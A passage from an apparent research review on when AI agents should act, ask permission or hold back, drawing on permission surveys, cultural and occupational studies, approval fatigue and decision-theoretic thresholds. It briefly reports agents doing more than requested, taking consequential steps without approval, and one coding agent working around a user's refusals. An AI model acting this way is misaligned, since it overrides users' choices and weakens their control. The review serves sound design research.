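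The clearest evidence of variation within one person is still that participants approved 24 of the 56 requests that followed an earlier "never". These approvals came from 17 of the 35 people, so a few changeable participants don't account for them. Wording may explain some of the approvals. The earlier examples asked whether the agent should act "on its own", and a person can say never to that while remaining open to a request. Yan's instructions defined "never" as a complete block, but some participants may not have applied that definition when they answered.

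The earlier answers still helped predict decisions. Yan's counts imply that people who had given a milder answer ("ask" or "automatically") later approved 78 of 112 such actions (70%), excluding the airport call, which had no matching example. An agent that knows a user once said "never" should expect a refusal more often than it otherwise would, but should not be confident of one. This limits what personalization can achieve, since predictions based on even a perfect record of users' earlier answers would have been wrong about many of their decisions that day.

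The permission design seems to matter too. In the step-by-step group, most people refused six of the seven actions. In the rule-writing group, most of the people whom the agent asked approved six of the seven; the exception was the public post, which 15 of 31 approved. Part of the difference arises because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw the request, but a difference remains when everyone is counted. Of all 35 rule-writers, including the ten who had forbidden access to private data and the two who had allowed it, 19 had the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 people who decided every step. A default based on the majority would therefore let the agent read private messages if a designer used the rule-writing group, but not if they used the step-by-step group. Yan's data can't show why the rule-writers approved more.

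The study is also limited because it is a preprint by a single author, it covers one scripted day, and nobody risked their own money or reputation. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, to bring it closer in size to the others. In the original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, the gap in blocked actions between them and the step-by-step group was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, so the late additions don't seem to have produced the main result. They don't affect the 29.4%, because none of them joined the step-by-step group. All the participants lived in one country, and cultural differences could add to the disagreement.

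### What smartphone users said would upset them

Researchers tried to rank users' objections long before such agents existed. Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012), in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, surveyed 3,115 smartphone users about 99 things an app might do, covering 54 kinds of access to the phone. Participants rated how upset they would be if an app did each thing without their permission, from "indifferent" to "very upset". This question comes closer to measuring objections than Yan's, because participants imagined that the action had already happened, but they were imagining a misbehaving app rather than an assistant trying to help. In follow-up questions to 41 users, people described the lowest-ranked risks as merely annoying and said the highest-ranked ones might lead them to seek legal or financial retribution.

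*Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices* (Lee, Egelman and colleagues, 2015) repeated five of the phone questions with 1,782 people. Of these, 6% said they would be very upset if an app made the phone vibrate, 20% if it connected to a Bluetooth device, 56% if it took screenshots of other apps, 58% if it unmuted a call and 92% if it sent calls or texts that cost money. A common default works well for the actions at either end of this list, but for those in the middle it will either seriously upset many people or block something that many others would have tolerated.

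Most of Lee and colleagues' survey concerned an invented headset that shared information about its wearer. People agreed most about the worst cases. Nearly everyone said they would be very upset if the headset shared their bank details, but ratings varied much more for mild items, such as the wearer's age or the music on the device. One mild item is relevant to the Thursday meeting, because accepting an invitation tells a colleague when the user is free. Ratings for sharing "when you are busy or interruptible" varied widely, and 29.5% of people said they would be very upset.

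In Lee and colleagues' study, the kind of information was the strongest predictor of whether someone would be very upset. The action explained little in Yan's data, but the two studies covered very different ranges. Lee and colleagues' items ran from the wearer's gender to video of the wearer undressed, while Yan chose actions that an eager assistant might propose and left out things that almost nobody would accept. How much disagreement a default for each kind of action can remove therefore depends on which actions an agent is likely to consider. Most of the hard decisions for a well-behaved agent will probably resemble those in Yan's study.

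People who scored higher on a questionnaire about privacy concerns were also more often very upset (a rank correlation of 0.45). This moderate correlation suggests a lasting difference between people, but it is too weak for an agent to predict how one person would react to one action.

*How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) turned the phone survey into a procedure for choosing defaults. If the user can easily undo an action, or if surveys show that users would find its abuse only annoying, the phone should allow it automatically and keep a visible record of which app was responsible. For other actions, the phone should, where possible, make permission part of what the user is already doing. For example, an app that wants to send a text opens an editable message, and the user presses send. If neither approach works, the phone should interrupt the user with a permission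 request or, as a last resort, ask for permission when the user installs the app.

Felt and colleagues applied this to 83 kinds of access and concluded that the phone could grant 55% of them automatically, while only 16% would need a request that interrupts the user. They kept that number low mainly because people who see the same warning repeatedly stop reading it.

Under the procedure, the agent should draft a reply about the Thursday meeting rather than simply accept. The lawyer can edit a draft before it goes out, but she can't undo a message once her colleague has read it, and losing the afternoon is more than an annoyance to her. The agent should also write a draft for the recruiter, because the procedure sorts actions by how users in general rate them and treats every user the same. When permission is granted automatically, people with unusual objections have to find the record and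 undo the action afterwards. That is reasonable for a changed wallpaper, but it doesn't help a minority who object strongly to something they can't reverse.

### How approval changes with experience

Yan's participants spent about eleven minutes with a simulated agent, but Anthropic has published figures from real use of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step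 in when something goes wrong.

On this account, the same person could want different defaults in their first month and their tenth. But the comparison uses different people at each level of experience, and those who disliked the agent's independence may have stopped using it well before their 750th session. The averages also don't show how users at the same stage differ. A rate of 40% could mean that four in ten experienced users always let the agent run, or that nearly all of them do so but only for some projects. Personalization would help in the first case, while in the second the agent would need to know more about the project.

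The product's settings also affect these numbers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Some of the increase may therefore come from users who wanted the agent to have more independence from the start but took a while to change the setting.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. By the calculation in Yan's study, a default of going ahead would then be wrong 3% of the time, roughly a tenth of the error rate for Yan's seven actions. Much of the gap must come from the actions themselves, since most of Claude Code's requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But some of the approvals may be weak evidence of what users want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes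 "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A mail agent that learned from approvals given without reading could wrongly conclude that the lawyer is happy for it to accept anything.

Anthropic has since changed the default on several of its plans to auto mode, in which software reviews actions in the user's place. Customers on those plans now have to change a setting if they want to approve each step themselves. Future figures on how many people let the agent run will be hard to compare with the earlier ones, because users who leave the setting alone now count as wanting the agent to work independently, when they used to count as wanting control.

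Interruptions are probably better evidence of objections than refusals are, because the agent is already working when the user steps in. But a user may also interrupt to correct a mistake or add a detail, and the interruption rate doesn't distinguish these cases from objections to the action itself.

### Objections after the agent has acted

Few studies have asked people what they think of an action once an agent has carried it out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for complaints in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They counted only posts that described a problem with how the agent had handled the work, such as doing more than the user requested or taking a consequential step without approval, and left out complaints that the agent wasn't capable enough. A language model found 4,367 such posts. The researchers checked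 a sample by hand and found that nearly all the posts it had labelled as complaints were labelled correctly, but that it had missed about a third of the complaints.

That is under 3% of the posts, but it doesn't measure how often users object to what agents do. Mittal and colleagues warn that people choose what to post about, and they used Reddit to identify kinds of complaint rather than to estimate how common they are. The posts also can't show disagreement about a single action. If an agent accepted the Thursday meeting for both the lawyer and the recruiter, the lawyer might write an angry post, but the recruiter would have no reason to post.

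Mittal and colleagues also presented failures to 73 experienced users of agents. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, and people who had never experienced a failure expected it to be harder to notice than people who had. Users can't object to failures they don't know about, so a low rate of complaints may partly reflect how hard the failures are to notice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, adds that users may regain control only after a consequential action has begun or finished, and treats this as a separate failure from an error that nobody notices. The lawyer could suffer from both if she found out about the meeting on Thursday morning.

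Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, came closest to measuring objections directly. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a computer, for five tasks and asked for ratings after each one. The tasks were finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work and checking an assignment before submission. The study used invented documents and a test email account.

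Students were often unhappy that the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, and it matches the lawyer's complaint. The reaction was strongest for the email task, where, on five-point scales, students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 and their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65. The assignment check had higher stakes but did not cause the same reaction, so Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people become wary when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. But only the email task clearly combined the two, and students may just be nervous about writing to professors.

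For 20 students to average 4.65, at least 13 must have chosen the top of the scale, so they largely agreed that the agent should ask before sending an email. The average trust score of 3.10 is harder to interpret, because it could come from 20 students with moderate trust or from a sharply divided group.

Yan similarly found that most people agreed the agent should ask but disagreed about the answer. Of the 35 people who wrote rules, 31 wanted the agent to ask before sending or publishing anything. When the agent asked those 31 whether it could post that they were travelling, 15 said yes and 16 said no. The recruiter and the lawyer might likewise both want a new agent to ask about Thursday, then give it opposite answers. They may not want it to keep asking for long, since many experienced Claude Code users have stopped approving each step.

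## Differences between cultures and professions

If what counts as "reasonable" depends on the user's role, an agent would accept meetings for recruiters but not for lawyers. It could also vary its behavior by country, acting more freely where people tend to welcome it. Such a *group default* lies between a single default for everyone and personalization. How well it works depends partly on why members of the group object, because not every reason applies to all of them.

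### A taste, a norm and a duty

The lawyer might object to the Thursday acceptance as a matter of *taste*. She likes long, empty afternoons and thinks best in them. Nobody else has a stake in this, and she can make an exception whenever she wants. The agent should learn her preference from her answers or habits and follow it.

Or she might object because of a *social norm*, a shared understanding of what an act signals. Suppose the colleague is a senior partner, and people at her firm answer partners personally. An acceptance that arrives four seconds after the invitation suggests that she couldn't be bothered to reply. She may not mind automated replies herself and might happily let the agent answer anyone else, so knowing her tastes doesn't help the agent much. It has to know who will read the message and how that reader will take it. The agent can often avoid the problem by drafting a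 reply in the form the partner expects and letting the user send it. She can break the norm, but she may lose some of the partner's goodwill.

Her objection could also come from a *role duty*, an obligation that comes with her work and protects somebody else. For example, the acceptance that mentions a client's dropped lawsuit might be going to a colleague at another firm. Only the client, not the lawyer, can give the agent permission to send it. If she has told the agent to accept everything, that instruction overrides a default about her tastes but not the duty. The agent should remove the detail or hold the message for her to review, whatever it has learned about her preferences.

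### What a lawyer's duty covers

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses agents at the request of the state's supreme court. It notes that an agent may have standing access to a law firm's email, client files and calendars, and tells lawyers to limit that access. Lawyers must not set up an agent to permit "autonomous external transmission of client information", including automated communications, without appropriate safeguards and human review. They must also follow any client instructions that restrict the use of AI, and must not let an AI system file documents or communicate with a court on its own.

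A reply to a colleague at the same firm that says only "Thursday at three works" probably contains no client information, so a lawyer's duty of confidentiality doesn't rule it out. It would matter if the calendar entry named a client and the acceptance copied that name to someone outside the firm. Some messages about a case are also allowed. The American Bar Association's model rule permits disclosures that a client has implicitly authorized for the lawyer to do the work, which would normally cover telling the other side when she can attend a hearing. Her profession hardly matters when she asks the agent to arrange a dinner with friends. The agent therefore has to check what a message contains and who will receive it, and can't rely on the user's job title alone.

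The recruiter also has obligations to job candidates. A candidate may not want her current employer to know that she is looking, so a meeting acceptance that names her could harm her, even though the recruiter wants the meeting.

Professional duties are the safest basis for a group default because they bind every member of the profession in a given place, including those who dislike them. An agent can withhold a Californian lawyer's client information without guessing about her personality. But it needs to know where she practises, because the State Bar of California reminds lawyers to check the rules of each jurisdiction that licenses them.

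### What three cultural groups want from AI

Tastes and norms are harder to infer from a group. Cultural psychologists distinguish between settings where people tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings and settings where people tend to see themselves as closely connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. Based on this distinction, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, expected people in the first kind of setting to want control over AI, and people in the second to want a connection with it and to accept a more active AI.

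In their main study, Ge and colleagues analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six imagined future AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that supports teamwork. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected with it. They then made nine choices between a less active and a more active ideal AI, such as "AI has little autonomy" or "AI has autonomy". The researchers scored the less active option as 1 and the more active one as 2, and called the overall result the AI's "capacities to influence".

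The last column of the table shows eta squared, the share of the variation in all the answers that comes from differences between the three groups. The figure for autonomy was calculated from the published group averages.

| | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
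| Capacities to influence (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |
| Chose "AI has autonomy" | 28% | 48% | 76% | About 16% |

The largest difference, in capacities to influence, is less relevant to agents than it looks. This measure covers whether an AI should have feelings, need care from people or have a body, and none of these matters when an agent answers an invitation. The question about control is closer to whether an agent should check before acting, and group membership accounts for only 5% of the variation in answers to it. In a random pair of one European American and one Chinese participant, the European American would place more importance on control only about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Chinese participants also wanted control, with an average well above the middle of the scale.

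About three quarters of the Chinese participants chose autonomy on the autonomy question, compared with about a quarter of the European Americans. But they were describing an ideal AI that doesn't exist, and someone may like the idea of an autonomous AI yet resent a particular message it sends. Ge and colleagues say they don't know whether the stated preferences predict behavior with a real system. The Chinese participants were also younger and more often male than the other groups, though the differences between the groups remained after adjustment for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

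The answers also don't show whether people were expressing a personal taste or a social norm. A participant may want AI to stay in the background because she finds it irritating, or because she thinks others would consider her rude for letting a machine speak for her.

### How a default travels through the model

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) compared workplace emails from Japan and the United States in which people asked for favours, disagreed or refused something. The two countries' emails differed significantly in style. Researchers had long proposed such differences but had little direct evidence from email. If the lawyer has to turn down the Thursday meeting, wording that sounds ordinary in one country might therefore sound too blunt or too vague in the other.

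In the same experiment, some writers received an AI draft and were free to change every word. When the draft was in a style foreign to their culture, it still moved their writing towards that style, compared with what people wrote without AI.

A default can reach a new population in this way without anyone choosing it. Models favour the most common patterns, as Arbel points out, and some populations write far more of the training text than others. The people whose judgements guide a model's further training also have their own habits. When a user leaves something open, such as how to decline a meeting, the model fills the gap with a pattern it has learned. The user edits the result lightly and sends it. If enough people do this, the borrowed style becomes common where they live.

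The experiment measured only how the drafts affected writers. The drafts had a set style, so the results can't show which country's style a model would choose by itself. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers were slightly closer to those of some demographic groups than others, but they did not ask about messages or meetings.

The effect could be larger when an agent acts than when it only drafts text. The writers in the experiment saw the text and could correct it. A user whose agent sends the refusal directly contributes nothing to its style, and may not find out that the recipient thought it rude.

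### How much an occupation settles

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, conducted between January and May 2025. For each task they performed themselves, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do it completely. They also rated how much human involvement the task would need if AI were used, from H1 (none) to H5 (essential).

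H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5, while travel agents and medical transcriptionists mostly chose H2. Lawyers most often chose H3, although AI experts who rated the same tasks thought H2 would usually be enough. Workers rated how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively, so their answers combine what they want with what they think an AI can do, and agents have improved a great deal since early 2025.

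Some differences between tasks look very large. Tax preparers gave an average rating of 5.00, the highest possible, to having an AI schedule appointments with clients. Ticket agents gave an average of 1.67 to having an AI contact customers or travel agents to tell them about changes or confirm reservations. A designer could easily conclude that a mail agent should act freely for tax preparers and hold back for ticket agents.

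The individual ratings don't support that conclusion. Shao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separated differences between tasks from variation among ratings of the same task, after allowing for traits such as age, income and attitudes to AI. The variance was 0.066 between tasks and 1.254 among ratings of the same task, so differences between tasks made up about 5% of the total. Each task belongs to one occupation, and only people in that occupation rated it, so this 5% already includes differences between occupations. Occupation can't explain much more, apart from whatever the model attributed to traits such as income and education.

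If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, two workers rating the same task would differ by about 1.26 points on the scale on average, and two workers rating different tasks by about 1.30. Workers rating the same task, who therefore share an occupation, are only about 0.04 points closer to each other on average.

The extreme averages are also partly due to chance. Only ten tax preparers and ten ticket agents took part, so an average of 1.67 means that three, six or nine of them rated the task. With six raters, the same variances imply that only about a quarter of the gap between a task's average and the overall average reflects a real difference. Scheduling by tax preparers and confirmations by ticket agents are also at opposite ends of a list of 844 tasks, and chance will have exaggerated many of the averages at those ends.

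Shao and colleagues view the 5% more positively, as evidence that the task has a real influence on people's ratings. That is reasonable for deciding which products to build, since an average can be useful even when individuals vary widely around it. An average is much less useful for deciding what one user would object to. The researchers also repeated the analysis on 238 tasks selected because workers agreed about them and rated them far from the overall average, and the share between tasks rose to about 40%. But selecting tasks this way would raise the figure almost automatically. The result suggests that people in an occupation agree about some tasks, but a designer would still need a survey to find out which ones.

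Creative work may be one such area. Workers in arts, design and media, on average, rated only 17.1% of their tasks above the midpoint, compared with 46.1% across all sectors. One art director was happy for AI to make the workflow less tedious but wanted "no content creation". An agent could respect that by answering the art director's mail but leaving the creative work alone. The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a small drop in a task's average rating can move it below the midpoint.

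The survey also doesn't distinguish duty from taste. People who thought a task needed at least moderate collaboration could select reasons, including that it had "ethical, sensitive, or subjective aspects". A lawyer protecting a client and a designer protecting her personal style could both have chosen that reason.

### Disagreement within one profession

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied one profession in more detail. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. All of them had used AI agents.

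Almost all the practitioners (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of permission. They disagreed about what they would never grant: 61.7% chose access to sensitive data, 58.9% chose email or other personal information, 56.1% chose full administrative control of the machine, and 23.4% chose deletion. Some (20.6%) approved requests by default, while others (22.4%) refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time.

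A profession-wide default that ruled out email would go against the preferences of as many as 41.1% of these practitioners. The true figure is probably lower, because people who didn't choose "never" might still refuse most requests. Some who chose "never" may have been thinking of a coding agent, which has no reason to read their mail. They might let a mail agent read it, since 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

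Caution also depended on the setting. In the survey, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so the same programmer might want a different default for each. Duties may explain part of this. For example, some interviewees ruled out giving an agent confidential company data, which they may have been obliged to protect. But the survey didn't measure whether people refused out of duty or unease.

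After a user refuses a request, what the agent may do next depends on the reason for the refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the lawyer rejects a draft because she dislikes its wording, the agent can reasonably try different wording. If she rejects it because it reveals something about a client, the agent must not put the same fact in a calendar note or a voicemail either.

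Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, but the study was not designed to compare countries. It included only software practitioners, so it shows how much they disagree with one another but not whether they differ from lawyers or recruiters.

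### When a group default helps

The argument for group defaults is that they need little personal data and can suit more people than a single default. In a hypothetical case, an agent serves 1,000 lawyers, 600 of whom would object to it accepting meeting invitations automatically, and 1,000 recruiters, 400 of whom would object. If the agent accepts for everyone, it takes an unwanted action for 1,000 users. If it accepts only for recruiters, it misjudges 800 users: 400 recruiters who object and 400 lawyers who would have welcomed the meeting. Compared with accepting for everyone, the group default is better for 600 lawyers and worse for 400.

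A difference between two groups doesn't always justify different defaults. If 90% of lawyers and 60% of recruiters objected to an action, most people in both groups would still want the agent not to take it. If acting against a user's wishes and holding back unnecessarily are equally bad, group defaults are more accurate than a shared one only when the majorities in different groups want different things.

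Ge and colleagues' autonomy question meets this condition. The 348 participants split almost evenly, so a common default would go against the choices of about 174 of them, or half. Separate defaults for the three groups would go against about 114, or a third. The whole improvement comes from the Chinese participants, 28 of whom would now get autonomy they hadn't chosen. African American participants were so evenly divided that any default would be wrong for nearly half of them. The improvement also depends on the mix of people in the study, and a company whose users mostly come from one group would gain much less.

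This is the strongest evidence for a cultural default in these data, but it concerns an imagined AI. The evidence for occupational defaults is weaker, because people in the same occupation disagree almost as much as people in different ones. A default based on occupation would mostly stereotype users, because the average preference in an occupation is a poor guide to what any one member wants.

Stereotyping is also objectionable for reasons other than how often it is wrong. A lawyer who wants her slots filled may accept having to change a setting that is the same for everyone. She has more reason to complain if the agent doesn't fill them because of what it assumes about lawyers. The agent may also have to guess a user's culture from a name or a language, and someone with a Chinese name may have lived in Ohio all her life. Ge and colleagues warn that regions within China differ, and that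 African Americans may draw on different cultural ideas in different situations.

Supporters of cultural defaults can reply that a common default isn't neutral, because it usually comes from a particular culture. If an agent writes everyone's refusals in an American style, its Japanese users have to correct them. This is a good argument about norms, but nationality is still a poor guide when the agent has better evidence. The lawyer's earlier letters to the partner show how they address each other, and the agent can follow that style without deciding which culture she belongs to. With a new recipient it has no such letters, so a draft based on local convention is a sensible start, as long as she sees it before it is sent.

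Nobody seems to have measured how users in different countries or professions react to the same action after an agent has taken it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 45 uses of AI, including scheduling appointments, offers a suitable design. Every respondent judged tasks from the same nine areas of life, so researchers can tell whether a person delegates little in general or whether most people delegate little in a particular area. A similar study could show lawyers and recruiters in several countries a message accepting a Thursday meeting, tell them that the agent has already sent it, and ask whether they object and whether the reason is a taste, a norm or a duty.

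## What it costs to act wrongly, to hold back wrongly and to ask

Even with an accurate count of the users who would object to the Thursday acceptance, a designer needs to know how much harm each kind of error does, and how much of a burden asking is, to decide what the agent should do. If nine users in ten are glad of the acceptance, accepting for everyone can still be a mistake, because the tenth may lose more than the other nine gain together.

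### A rule for acting, asking and holding back

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out this trade-off for a program much like the agent in our example. LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype, read each email its user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

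Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The program weights these values by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest expected value. A simplified version of the rule needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that this user would welcome the action
- *B*, the benefit of a welcome action, which the user misses if the agent holds back
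- *L*, the loss from an unwanted action
- *c*, the cost of asking

If *p* is the probability that the user would welcome an action, *B* is the benefit if they do, *L* is the loss if they don't, and holding back counts as zero, then acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). Asking first is worth *pB* − *c*, where *c* is the burden of asking, because the agent then acts only when the action is welcome. Asking is therefore better than holding back when *pB* is greater than *c*, and better than acting without asking when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*.

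Suppose a welcome acceptance saves the lawyer two minutes, while an unwanted one takes up an hour because she has to write to the colleague, find another time and get back into her case. Reading and answering a question takes her half a minute. These figures are invented, but they give the rule definite thresholds.

| Choice | Condition | With *B* = 2, *L* = 60, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act rather than hold back | *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*) | *p* above 96.8% |
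| Ask rather than act | (1 − *p*)*L* > *c* | *p* below 99.2% |
| Ask rather than hold back | *pB* > *c* | *p* above 25% |

The agent should leave the message alone if *p* is below 25%, accept without asking if *p* is above 99.2%, and ask in between. The 96.8% threshold matters only when the agent can't ask, for instance because the lawyer is in court and the colleague needs an answer within the hour.

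Asking a recruiter before accepting an invitation can save more time than accepting without asking, even when the recruiter is 98% likely to say yes. Over 100 such invitations, accepting without asking saves 196 minutes but loses 120, for a net gain of 76 minutes. Asking each time saves the same 196 minutes and takes 50, for a net gain of 146.

Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a missed action does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut came with default values for the outcomes, and users could change those values or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. Setting the thresholds is probably easier for most people, since many could say "only if you're nearly certain" but few could express the harm of an unwanted meeting in minutes.

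### Approvals that users later regret

The rule so far depends on users answering correctly. Suppose instead that they approve a share *r* of the actions they would resent, because they are busy or misread the question. Asking is then worth only *pB* − (1 − *p*)*rL* − *c*, and it beats holding back when *p* is greater than (*c* + *rL*)/(*B* + *rL*).

If *r* is 0.4, this threshold rises from 25% to about 94%. With 100 invitations and *p* at 80%, the 80 welcome meetings save 160 minutes, but the user also approves eight of the 20 unwanted ones, which wastes 480 minutes, and the questions take another 50. The agent would have done better to leave all 100 alone. A question now prevents only 60% of the losses, so the threshold for acting without asking falls slightly, to 98.6%. If *r* is above about 0.74, asking is never the best option with these figures.

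Nobody seems to have measured *r* for a mail agent. In Yan's study, the people who decided every step approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. That is close to 0.4, but they may have welcomed many of those actions.

In a similar study of coding, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

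If *r* is 86% in the example, a question would have to take less than about 16 seconds of the user's time for asking to be the best option at any value of *p*. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision (142 seconds for 18), but they had nothing else to do, so this figure leaves out the time a user needs to return to interrupted work.

Real users may do better than Anthropic's testers, who had none of their own code at stake. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic used the results to argue for its own product, auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session agrees with the accounts of software practitioners, who told Salerno and colleagues that they clicked through familiar prompts, became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

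The cost of a question is larger than *c* because each question also makes the user a little less attentive to later ones, which raises *r* for the rest of the day. If the agent asks the lawyer about every team meeting, she gets used to pressing yes, and she may press it again when a reply names a client. An agent that judges separately whether each question is worthwhile will ask too many.

Asking users more questions may also lead them to switch the questions off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and lists user review as a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions had been approved automatically, a setting some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These are reports of things that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval works out well. According to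 Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts turned off.

### Better questions and better moments

Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. A prompt may show a command without showing what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A mail agent can make the same mistake by asking the lawyer "Reply to your colleague?", which sounds harmless, when the reply would commit her to a meeting on Thursday afternoon. "Give up Thursday afternoon for this meeting?" would take her longer to answer, but it would probably lower *r*.

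Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may find a plan easier to judge than a single command. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for a change, so closer attention doesn't explain the whole difference.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. This would help people save their attention for requests where *L* is large. The lawyer could skim a request to move a calendar entry and read a request to write to someone more carefully.

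The timing of a question also matters. LookOut's developers measured how long people spent on a message before turning to their calendars, which increased with the message's length up to a point, and they had LookOut delay its offers of help to match. A question that arrives while the lawyer is still reading the colleague's message interrupts her, even if she would welcome it ten seconds later.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, point out that Horvitz's method covers single decisions, while current agents take many steps that depend on one another. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Participants typically checked the result, looked for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but constant checking was no better, and one participant said they would "rather do it myself".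 The researchers then built a model that places checks where they minimise the total expected time. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

The same reasoning applies to the lawyer, although she objects to something the agent did correctly and the participants were repairing the agent's mistakes. Suppose the Thursday meeting is across town, and the agent accepts it, then books a taxi and moves a dental appointment. If she objects to the meeting, she has to undo three things, so the agent should ask before it accepts rather than before it books the taxi.

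### What it is worth to know each user

Designers can't always rely on the agent asking, so they also need to know how much is lost by using one default for everyone. Suppose a share *q* of users would welcome the acceptance. If the agent accepts for everyone, the average result per user is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*. If it holds back for everyone, the result is zero. An agent that knew each user's wish would accept only for those who welcome it, giving an average of *qB*.

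Knowing each user's wish therefore improves on the better of the two defaults by *qB* or (1 − *q*)*L*, whichever is smaller. If the better default is to hold back, the agent gains *qB* by taking wanted actions it would have missed. If the better default is to act, the agent avoids a loss of (1 − *q*)*L* from unwanted actions.

| Share who welcome the action | Value of knowing each user, if *L* = 60 | Value of knowing each user, if *L* = 2 |
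|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 96.8% | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 0.02 |

The benefit *B* is two minutes in both columns. When few users would welcome the action, the agent should hold back by default. Each additional user who would welcome it then misses the benefit, so the value of knowing what each user wants rises with *q*. Once *q* is high enough for the agent to act by default, each additional user who welcomes the action leaves one fewer with an unwanted action, so the value falls. The value peaks at *q* = *L*/(*B* + *L*), where the total losses from the two errors are equal. Neither default is better at that point, so the designer gains the most from learning which users would welcome the action.

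If taking an unwanted action is as bad as missing a wanted one, asking is most useful when users split evenly. If it is 30 times as bad, asking is most useful when 96.8% of users welcome the action. A designer who looks only for questions that divide users evenly would overlook the second case.

A default based on what most users want can do a lot of harm when acting wrongly is so much worse than holding back wrongly. In the invented survey in which seven users in ten like an agent to fill their free slots, accepting for everyone loses an average of 16.6 minutes per user per invitation. Holding back loses no time but misses benefits worth 1.4 minutes.

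When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, separate defaults for two groups can also be useful even if most people in both groups want the same thing. If 99% of recruiters and 60% of lawyers welcomed an acceptance, the agent should accept for the recruiters and hold back for the lawyers, because only the recruiters are above the 96.8% threshold.

The value of knowing each user is an upper limit on what personalization can add to the best single default, since real agents have to guess. A guess changes what the agent does only if it moves *p* across one of the thresholds. Suppose the agent learns enough about the recruiter to raise *p* from 70% to 90%. If he answers questions reliably, the agent should ask at either estimate.

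### When to make users choose

An agent can ask a user once, at sign-up, what they want and apply the answer to every later invitation. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studies when an organisation should require such a choice instead of setting a default, using evidence from an American company's 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement savings scheme.

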